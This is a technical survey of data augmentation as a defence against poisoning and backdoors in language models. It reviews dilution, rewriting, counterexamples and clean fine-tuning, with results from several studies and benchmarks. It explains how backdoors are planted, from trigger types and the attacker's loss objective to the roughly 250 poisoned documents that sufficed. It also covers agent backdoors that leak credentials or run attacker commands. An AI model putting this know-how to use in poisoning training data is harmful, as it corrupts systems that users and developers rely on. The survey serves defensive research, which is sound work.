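# Data augmentation as a defence against poisoned and adversarial training data in language models

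## How training data is poisoned and what augmentation can change

Data augmentation means making new training examples from existing ones, or adding generated ones, before or during the training of a machine-learning model. Engineers have long used it to enlarge small datasets, for example by flipping a photograph or replacing a word with its synonym. It has also become a defence against data poisoning in language models, in which an attacker places or alters training examples to change how the finished model behaves. Language models are exposed to this because they learn from far more text than their developers could read, much of it written by strangers. Defenders can use augmentation without first finding the poisoned examples, because clean or altered data may outweigh, garble or contradict them.

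### Where the poison gets in

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller collection chosen for a purpose. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good answers, safety tuning adds harmful requests paired with refusals, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of which answers are better. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning and human feedback as points where poisoned data can enter. It also lists in-context learning, where the bad examples are in the prompt of a finished model, so no change to the training data can help.

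An attacker can target pretraining by putting text on the public web and waiting for someone to collect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, treat this as a practical route. They assume that the attacker can change a fixed number of examples in any way and wants the model to otherwise look normal. For fine-tuning, where outside contractors often supply the data, they suggest that an attacker might infiltrate those contractors, though they say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less well.

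*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that fine-tuning is nevertheless a frequent target, probably in part because it takes less compute than pretraining. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on poisoned data in under five minutes, whereas Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch for their main experiment. Most evidence on defences also concerns fine-tuning, presumably for the same reason.

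*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning, in which the victim trains the model with their own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training and hands over a finished model. A victim who holds the poisoned dataset can add to it or rewrite it before training, but one who has downloaded a poisoned model has no dataset to repair and can only train the model further on their own examples.

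### Backdoors, triggers and poison without a trigger

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a particular cue is present. The cue is the trigger. Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant, and a salt merchant wants it to advertise an imaginary brand, Pellow Salt. The merchant plants recipes in which the advertisement follows some cue. The finished assistant gives ordinary recipes to nearly everyone and plugs Pellow Salt when the cue turns up. The cue could take several forms:

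- an inserted word: the request contains the made-up word "velbrix";
- a sentence structure: the request opens with a conditional clause, as in "If I had two eggs left, what could I bake?";
- a style: the request imitates Shakespearean English;
- a topic: the request concerns soup, in any words at all.

Fendley and colleagues call a fixed string such as "velbrix" a concrete trigger, and use "meta-trigger" for a cue that depends on meaning or form, such as a question about soup. The difference matters to a defender because rewording a request will probably remove "velbrix" but won't change the topic of a question about soup. Any customer may also set off the backdoor by asking about soup, whereas only someone who knows the trigger will type "velbrix".

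Triggerless poisoning changes the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, without needing a cue. The merchant plants the advertisement in recipes of every kind, and the assistant recommends Pellow Salt to everybody. Halloran and Bhatt call this poison injection and describe a more serious version in which harmful examples weaken a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary safety tests can reveal that damage because the tester does not have to guess a cue. Fendley and colleagues use a related category, the "identity trigger", in which the attacker leaves the input unchanged. That category also includes some topic-based attacks, so the two terms do not match exactly.

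How does a model learn to behave well and badly at once? Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's training objective as two sums:

total loss = Σ(clean) L(f(x), y) + Σ(poisoned) L(f(x*), t)

Here f(x) is the model's output on an input x, and y is the correct answer. The input x* contains the trigger, and t is the answer the attacker wants. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from the answer in the data. Training adjusts the model to make the total small. Because the trigger distinguishes poisoned inputs from clean ones, a large model can shrink both sums by giving y to ordinary requests and t to triggered ones. It loses little performance on ordinary inputs, so a test made up of ordinary inputs can miss the backdoor.

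### Poisoned training data and adversarial inputs

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts. Some attacks alter only the training data. Evasion attacks alter only the inputs to a model already in use. An input altered to make the model err is called an adversarial example. For instance, a program that sorts film reviews might read "a dull film" as negative and "a dul film" as positive, although nobody tampered with its training data. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a behaviour during training and activates it with a trigger in a later input. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes poisoning from adversarial attacks by whether the attacker needs access to the training data, which only poisoning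 requires.

The literature often conflates backdoors with adversarial examples because in both cases a small change to the input flips the output. But a backdoor is a weakness that the attacker trained into the model, whereas an adversarial example exploits one the model already had.

The terminology adds to the confusion between poisoning and test-time attacks. Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples and training the model to handle them correctly. It is a form of data augmentation, but it targets inputs altered at test time, and good results against those inputs are not by themselves evidence that a model resists poisoning. Some techniques have also been used against both kinds of attack. Earlier researchers paraphrased users' prompts to break up hostile wording before a trained model processed it, and Halloran and Bhatt applied the idea to training data. A jailbreak,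 a prompt crafted to get past a model's safety training, is also a test-time attack, but poisoned training data can lead to the same harmful answer.

### What a defender can do to the data

The two sums in Cheng and colleagues' formula are handy for seeing what each defence alters.

Dilution means adding clean examples so that poisoned ones form a smaller share of the data. This adds terms to the clean part of the training loss and leaves the poisoned part unchanged. It requires no knowledge of the attack, but it assumes that the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried, despite large differences in the amount of clean text.

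Editing and rewriting change the poisoned sum itself. Rewriting replaces each training example with a language model's new version of it, and paraphrasing is rewriting that aims to keep the meaning. Because the defender does not know which examples are poisoned, they change all of them, hoping to remove the trigger in x*, turn the attacker's answer t into an acceptable one, or both. Removing only the trigger could backfire. In the cooking case, the salt advertisement would then follow an ordinary request, turning a backdoor example into a triggerless one. The harm this does depends on how many clean examples answer such requests differently.

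A counterexample pairs the attacker's cue or request with a correct or harmless answer, such as a "velbrix" request followed by a plain recipe. It adds a third sum that directly opposes the poisoned one, since the same kind of input now has two different answers in the data. To write counterexamples, the defender must know, guess or reconstruct what to contradict. A defender who knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger can still pair harmful requests with refusals, in the hope that the model will also refuse when the trigger is present.

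The defender adds adversarial examples to the sum over clean examples. To make each one, the defender alters x in a way that would fool the model and keeps the correct answer y. This widens the range of inputs the model handles correctly, which may or may not include inputs that contain a trigger.

Filtering removes examples instead of adding or rewriting them. In the scheme of Cheng and colleagues, the defender inspects the samples, discards those that look poisoned and trains a fresh model on the rest, so each poisoned sample caught removes a term from the poisoned sum. Two error rates measure the filter's performance: the share of poisoned samples it lets through and the share of normal samples it discards. A poisoned example that the filter misses keeps its full effect, whereas rewriting is applied to every example, including those nobody suspected. Unlike filtering, though, augmentation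 can introduce new problems into the data if the added or rewritten text is flawed. A defender can use both methods.

Goldblum and colleagues similarly distinguish defences that detect poisoning from those that produce a sound model despite it, and most augmentation belongs to the second group. Halloran and Bhatt classify defences by whether they are applied before, during or after fine-tuning. Augmentation can be used at any of these stages, but once the model has learned the backdoor, the defender must remove it rather than prevent it.

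### Measuring an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, but researchers choose what counts as success in each study. For a model that sorts texts into classes, it can be the rate at which the trigger flips the label. When Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German at a trigger, they counted the replies that switched. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, they measured perplexity, a gauge of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

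The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* shows how much the measured success of a defence can depend on the criterion. Its author trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer a trigger with one fixed refusal, then tried to remove the backdoor by subtracting a vector from the model's internal activations. The removal looked 95% effective when judged by a count of the exact phrase, but many of the supposedly cured replies were the same refusal in slightly different words. When the author instead counted good answers, relative to the model's normal rate of good answers, the figure dropped to 46%. This was one person's experiment on 256 prompts, with another language model as judge, and it tested a change to the model's activations rather than augmentation. However, exact-phrase counting would distort a test of augmentation just as badly.

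The success rate with the trigger should therefore be read alongside two other measures. Clean accuracy, or accuracy without the trigger, measures whether the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. This measure can be narrow. In the language-switching test, it is the share of untriggered replies that stay in English, whatever their quality. Near-trigger accuracy measures the same behaviour on prompts with a similar but distinct cue, such as "velbrin" instead of "velbrix", and so shows how precisely the model has learned the trigger. An attacker wants all three numbers to be high, whereas a defender wants the success rate to fall sharply while both accuracies stay high.

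General capability is a separate measure of whether the model still answers questions, summarises and reasons as well as it did before the defence. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero on harmful requests but is useless. Fendley and colleagues add persistence as a measure of how far the poison's effect survives later clean training, a defence or a change of task.

A fall in attack success rate can be reported in percentage points or as a relative percentage, and readers may confuse the two. If a defence brings the rate down from 20% to 5%, that is a fall of 15 percentage points but a relative reduction of 75%, because 15 is three quarters of 20. A reader who sees only "reduces attacks by 75%" may imagine a fall of 75 points from an attack that nearly always worked. The 58.8% improvement that Halloran and Bhatt report for their rewriting method is a fall from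 74.6% to 30.7%, or 43.9 points. It is safest to look for the success rate that remains after the defence is applied.

### BackdoorLLM

Studies that use different attacks, models and criteria are hard to compare without a shared benchmark. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides one, covering eight attacks in four families, with more than 200 experiments on six models. Weight poisoning edits the model's parameters directly. Hidden-state attacks steer its internal activations while it runs. Chain-of-thought attacks insert a false reasoning step into the worked examples in a prompt. Only the fourth family, data poisoning, puts poisoned examples in the training data, where augmentation can act on them.

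It contains five attacks, whose names recur throughout the defence literature. BadNets inserts a nonsense word at a random place in the request. VPI (virtual prompt injection) opens the request with a phrase that names a topic, and Sleeper opens it with a date. MTBA picks one of these three triggers for each example, and CTBA scatters all three through a single request. All five attacks rely on inserted text, including VPI, which elsewhere refers to topic triggers but here uses a fixed phrase. Results on these attacks therefore don't show whether a defence works against triggers made of sentence structure or style.

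An attacker may want the model to give false sentiment labels, produce hostile answers, refuse harmless requests with a stock reply ("targeted refusal") or comply with harmful ones. The benchmark calls this last goal "jailbreaking", although the cause is poisoned training rather than a clever prompt. In the jailbreaking set-up, half of the fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a far larger share than an attacker could realistically plant in a web-sized corpus.

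Li and colleagues tested seven defences, all of them against data poisoning and only on the refusal and jailbreaking tasks:

- asking GPT-4 to spot prompts that contain a trigger;
- fine-tuning the poisoned model on 100 clean examples;
- pruning, which removes less important weights;
- quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision;
- a search for a safer sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output;
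- CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes;
- CROW, which trains the model to keep its internal layers consistent under small perturbations.

Of the defences listed, only fine-tuning on clean examples clearly adds data, and it does so after the model has been trained on the poisoned set. None of them rewrites that set or adds counterexamples.

On targeted refusal with Llama-2-7B-Chat, clean fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate from 84.09% to 37.99%, CROW lowered it to 4.66%, and CleanGen to 0.09%. Jailbreaking was much harder to defend against. CleanGen left a success rate of 42.22%, and the five other defences with reported rates all ended between 83% and 86%. The paper gives an undefended average of 96.14% for jailbreaking, but every figure in that column matches its sentiment-misclassification results, which looks like a copying error. Its main results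 put undefended jailbreaking at 84.24%, which would mean that most of the defences had no effect. Li and colleagues suggest that a stock refusal gives a defence one fixed pattern to suppress, while harmful answers vary too much for that.

The benchmark measures success by comparing rates with and without the trigger, and uses perplexity to check text quality. Perplexity is a weak check, since a fluent refusal scores well. The project's notes, copied in ecosyste.ms' *backdoorllm*, also describe manual inspection and GPT-4 ratings from 0 to 5, and list accurate measurement of ordinary usefulness as an open challenge. The paper does not specify what makes a reply count as harmful in the jailbreaking tests. The unpoisoned models are an essential baseline, because two models can reach similar jailbreaking rates even though poisoning raised one far more than the other. On triggered prompts, the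 five attacks raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate only from 83.21% to 88.88% on average, while Llama-2-13B-Chat's rose from 15.79% to 89.83%.

### StrongREJECT

What counts as a harmful reply is the problem that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to solve. (Alexandra Souly also led the later pretraining study.) They built StrongREJECT for test-time jailbreaks, but its scoring works on any reply to a harmful request, whatever made the model give it. It has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Each prompt asks for something specific enough for a grader to check. A second language model then reads each prompt and reply and fills in a formula:

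score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates the reply's specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that complies but is vague nonsense. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.625.

Many earlier evaluators counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 replies and compared the automatic scores with the human median. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.484 on average, while StrongREJECT's grader overrated them by 0.012. The phrase search also tended to reverse the human ranking of jailbreak methods (its rank correlation with that ranking was −0.394, against 0.846 for StrongREJECT).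 HarmBench, a classifier that other researchers released at about the same time, came close to StrongREJECT on most of these measures. The phrase search did badly partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as more compliant, so many of the replies that weren't refusals contained little of use.

An average StrongREJECT score differs from an attack success rate because an average of 0.3 could mean that three in ten replies were fully harmful or that every reply was slightly harmful.

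The same paper warns about repetition in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests from which BackdoorLLM draws its jailbreaking prompts. Of its 520 prompts, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions. BackdoorLLM trains on 400 AdvBench prompts and tests on the other 120, so near-duplicates may well appear in both sets. If they do, a high success rate could partly reflect test requests that were nearly identical to ones in the training data.

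## Adding clean data to dilute the poison

Ten poisoned examples should do more harm among a hundred clean ones than among a million. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so fitting a tiny share of the data reduces that loss very little. If this is right, a developer who cannot find the poison can still dilute it with clean text, and the largest models should be the safest because they are trained on the most data.

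Researchers studying pretraining attacks used to build this assumption into their experiments by giving the attacker a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used in their pretraining study. That is a lot for an outsider to plant. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and let their share of the corpus fall as the models grew.

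### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using training compute efficiently, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They repeated each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

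The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, well past the threshold of 50. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was about as strong on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was less than a twentieth as large.

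The models also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, although by then the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Model size grew along with the clean data. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so their size may have cancelled out the extra dilution. The half and double runs hold the size fixed, but they vary the clean data only fourfold. An experiment on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, gives better evidence. The team resumed its training from the halfway point and added a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into one batch (the group of examples the model processes before each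 update of its weights). The team suspects the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

Clean training beforehand didn't protect Pythia either. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on only poisoned data. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches.

### A hundred times more clean data

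Fine-tuning allowed a much wider test. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a trigger followed the request. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved similarly. In its language-switching test, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, made more difference. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

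Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Here n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The attacker therefore needs three or four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The team warns against extrapolating far beyond the sizes they tested, because other formulas could fit the same points.

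The result has two larger limits. Gibberish and a switch of language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complicated one would need more poison. They also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The experiments show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a raw model of up to 13 billion parameters, but not whether the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

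### Why the overall share can mislead

A simple calculation explains why extra clean data helps so little. It is an idealisation. Suppose that the model can tell perfectly whether the trigger is present, and that it trains until it fits the data as well as possible. The dataset has p poisoned examples with the trigger, c clean examples without it, and m examples that contain the trigger but have correct answers. The poison then has two different shares:

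overall share = p / (p + c + m)

share among triggered examples = p / (p + m)

Let q be the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer when it sees the trigger. The triggered examples contribute this much to the training loss:

−p log q − m log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q equals p / (p + m), the share of triggered examples that are poisoned. The number of clean examples, c, doesn't appear in the expression because those examples only affect what the model does when the trigger is absent. With 250 poisoned examples, the shares are as follows.

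| Clean examples without the trigger (c) | Triggered examples with correct answers (m) | Overall share of poison | Share among triggered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.25% | 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.0025% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 750 | 0.25% | 25% |

Adding nearly ten million clean examples leaves the last column at 100%, while adding 750 counterexamples that contain the trigger lowers it to 25%. At 25%, a model that samples its replies would give the attacker's answer about a quarter of the time, and one that always picks the likelier of the two answers would never give it. A later section covers adding counterexamples as a defence.

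The calculation does not explain the threshold. With 100 poisoned documents, the poisoned share of examples containing the trigger is also 100%, yet the attack failed. Real training stops long before a perfect fit, and a model learns an association only after training on it a certain number of times.

The type of trigger should matter too. A made-up word such as "velbrix" occurs in no clean text, so m stays at zero however much clean data the developer adds. But if the trigger is the topic of soup, and one clean recipe in a hundred is for soup, then adding 75,000 ordinary recipes adds 750 triggered examples with correct answers. Dilution would then have the same effect as adding those counterexamples deliberately. This is a prediction from the formula, not a result from Souly and colleagues, who used only fixed strings as triggers. In triggerless poisoning, every relevant clean example counts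 towards m, so dilution should work best there.

### More complicated behaviour

Two papers from 2026 studied agents, which are models that act by running commands or calling other programs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on conversations about software work. The poisoned agent did the job it was given, but once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, it also sent the user's credentials to an outsider. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

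No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up close to half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often did. Success showed no steady trend with the poison's share of the data. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the attack works, although the threshold here is far above the few dozen that sufficed for Llama. The experiment is evidence that a high share of poison is not enough for an attacker, but it is weaker evidence that massive dilution is useless, because the clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

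Clean data did have one effect, which was to help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the backdoor activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger in 31 of the 36 models that had one. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit, and the rest would have been easier to catch. This fits the calculation, in which clean examples determine how the model behaves without the trigger. Adding clean data without removing any poison may therefore hide a backdoor better.

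Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data and then carried out the full post-training that the earlier study lacked. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In one set of runs, they used a four-billion-parameter model with a rare string as the trigger and lowered the share of poison in the corpus. At 0.1%, the finished agent ran the command on 20.0% of the test prompts. At 0.01% the figure was 0.8%, and at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. The slight rise is probably noise, as each dose had a single run. A prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked, so these figures are higher than the success rate for a single attempt.

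Even 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, had very little effect on a fully trained agent. This doesn't show that dilution works, because all these models were trained on 100 billion tokens. The number and share of poisoned documents therefore fell together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The result does suggest that the figure of 250 applies to one easy behaviour in a base model, and that harder behaviours need many more documents.

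### Poison without a trigger

The original intuition about shares holds up better when the attacker simply wants to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training length:

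(perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison's share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. A smaller share did less damage, but the team was surprised that the exponent a was not a whole number. If the loss varies smoothly with the share, a should in theory be 2. Poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, a small shift raises that loss roughly in proportion to ε². Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter.

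To explain the discrepancy, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In that problem, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is abundant, where q describes how quickly extreme examples thin out. If q is 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, and halving the poison's share removes about 37% of the damage in the first case and 65% in the second. Dilution may therefore help more when there is a lot of data for the model's size. In the language-model runs, though, both fitted constants changed with training time and model size, so adding clean data does not restore quality at a fixed rate.

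Triggerless poison can also have a specific aim, such as making a model prefer one company to another. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with added praise for one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the two names swapped. Clean models did so a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate in two of the models before any post-training. The token counts are estimates based on roughly 40 training tokens per parameter.

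| Model size | Poison's share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens gave similar shifts, although the shares differed tenfold. The match is rough. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points on about 600,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest model by only 11.2 points on about 520,000. Model size varied as well, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changes nothing except the clean data. Still, it is awkward for the prediction that dilution works best against triggerless poison. A likely reason is that few web pages weigh Boeing against Airbus, so adding general web text supplied little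 that competed with the praise. Clean data probably has to cover the same ground as the poison to dilute it. (Hidden preferences, which a later section covers, do depend on the share of affected data.)

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, removing text can protect a model better than adding more. Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters of an open pretraining dataset. Of the pages whose poisoned comments reached the filters, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. The filters removed both kinds of page at similar rates, so they would hardly have changed the poison's share among such pages. But they would have left only about 14 of 250 poisoned pages.

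### Clean training after the poison

Clean data works much better when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in. In the Llama experiments, mixing 100,000 clean examples with the poison had almost no effect, but when Souly and colleagues put the clean examples after the poison, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. Training on a mixed dataset keeps refreshing the backdoor. Once the poisoned examples stop, nothing in the training loss maintains the backdoor, and updates made for other purposes gradually disturb the weights it depends on. The idealised calculation leaves this out because it treats triggered and untriggered behaviour as entirely separate. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can still save the most trusted data for last.

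In pretraining the decline was slower and less even. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell at a pace that depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end. The team had only three such comparisons and drew no rule from them. In another run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so the backdoor became more precise before it became much weaker.

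Clean data works faster when it relates to the unwanted behaviour. To counter the backdoor that makes models switch to German, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples brought the attack success rate below 30% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero for Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they countered the behaviour it was meant to produce. The refusals discussed in a later section counter harmful answers in a similar way.

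In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that the benefit varies with the task. They poisoned four models with 60 examples each and then trained them further on clean examples from the original datasets. The trigger had cut the models' accuracy on negative film reviews to between 0.9% and 10.9%, and clean training restored it to between 95.7% and 98.0%. It also lowered one model's accuracy on positive reviews from 100% to 86.1%. On Massive, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant that the model sorts by subject, accuracy rose from at most 20% to between 68.4% and 76.6%, compared with 91% or more for unpoisoned models. The benefit also varied in BackdoorLLM, where 100 clean examples more than halved the rate of targeted refusals but barely changed the rate of jailbreaking.

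An older method tries to weaken the backdoor before the clean training begins. *Fine-mixing* (2022) blends the weights of the poisoned model with those of the original pretrained model, then fine-tunes the blend on a small clean dataset to restore its skill at the task. Its tests used BERT, a small language model often adapted to classify text. Fine-tuning the original BERT on 64 clean sentences gave an accuracy of only 70% to 80%, compared with 92% to 96% with the full training data, so it was worth salvaging what the poisoned model had learned. Neither ordinary fine-tuning nor fine-tuning combined with pruning removed the backdoors with so little loss of accuracy. But a developer whose pretraining corpus contained the poison can't use the method, because it needs a clean original model to blend in.

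When poison arrives in pretraining, the most important clean training is the post-training that every assistant goes through anyway. The evidence conflicts on how well this works in larger models. In the company-preference experiments, clean instruction tuning removed most of the bias, and more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points of bias and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. Hu and colleagues found that larger models did worse. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, their finished agents ran the attacker's command on 13.1% of prompts at the smallest size, 51.9% at the middle size and 92.7% at the largest. All three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison.

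The trigger may explain part of the disagreement. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer ordinary questions, where a triggerless bias appears, whereas the clean agent data probably contained few or no examples of the trigger. The form of the poison also mattered. Poison written as sample conversations gave an attack success rate of only 3.2% on the largest agent, while the 92.7% came from documents that stated the unwanted rule in ordinary prose. In the runs with those documents, the attack success rate was low straight after pretraining and rose sharply during the first stage of clean fine-tuning, when the model learned the format in which an agent receives its requests. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning could easily have missed the backdoor.

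## Editing, translating and blending training examples

Dilution leaves poisoned examples unchanged. A defender can instead alter all the training examples slightly, hoping to spoil the trigger before the model learns it. This approach has been used in image recognition, where developers already altered training pictures to make models more accurate.

### Blended images

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested whether four of these alterations also protect a model against poison:

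- mixup averages two pictures, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels in the same proportions;
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and divides the label according to area;
- cutout blanks out a rectangle and leaves the label alone;
- MaxUp makes several altered versions of a picture and trains the model on the one it handles worst.

In symbols, mixup turns two examples into one, using a random number λ between 0 and 1:

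x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The team trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. To plant a backdoor, they put a small square patch on pictures of one class, such as trucks, then checked whether the patch made the model label other things as trucks. When every truck had a patch, the attack's success rate was 100%. CutMix lowered it to 36%, but mixup left it unchanged. When only a tenth of the trucks had patches, the rate was 57% without a defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix. In a follow-up, *DP-InstaHide* (2021), CutMix lowered the success rate in the harshest setting from 98.3% to 14.1%, while mixup again made no difference.

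Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works because it often cuts the patch apart. The way it divides labels probably helps too. If mixup blends a patched truck and a clean deer equally, the patch appears at half strength and the label is half "truck", so the patch still predicts the label accurately. CutMix divides the label by area, and the patch is tiny, so a picture that is four-fifths deer may contain the whole patch while one that is four-fifths truck may contain none of it. The patch then predicts the label poorly, so the model has to learn what trucks look like. That would also explain why CutMix raised accuracy on clean pictures from 85% to 94% when every truck had a patch.

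The team's other test used Witches' Brew, an attack that needs no trigger. It makes faint changes to 1% of the training pictures so that the model mislabels one particular picture, which requires bending the boundary between two classes around a single point. Mixup trains the model to give a blend of two pictures a blend of their labels, which makes it harder to create such a small region of wrong answers.

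The team also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows which defence is in use. Here the attacker prepared the poison on a model trained with the same augmentation.

| Training method | Success of standard attack | Success of adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| mixup of two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
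| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Noise in every training update | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

Each figure is an average over 20 runs, so a 15-point gap amounts to about three runs. Even so, four-way mixup clearly did much worse once the attacker had planned for it. CutMix and ordinary mixup caused no loss in accuracy, consistent with the paper's title, but the two strongest augmentations reduced accuracy by about five or six points.

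### Editing individual words

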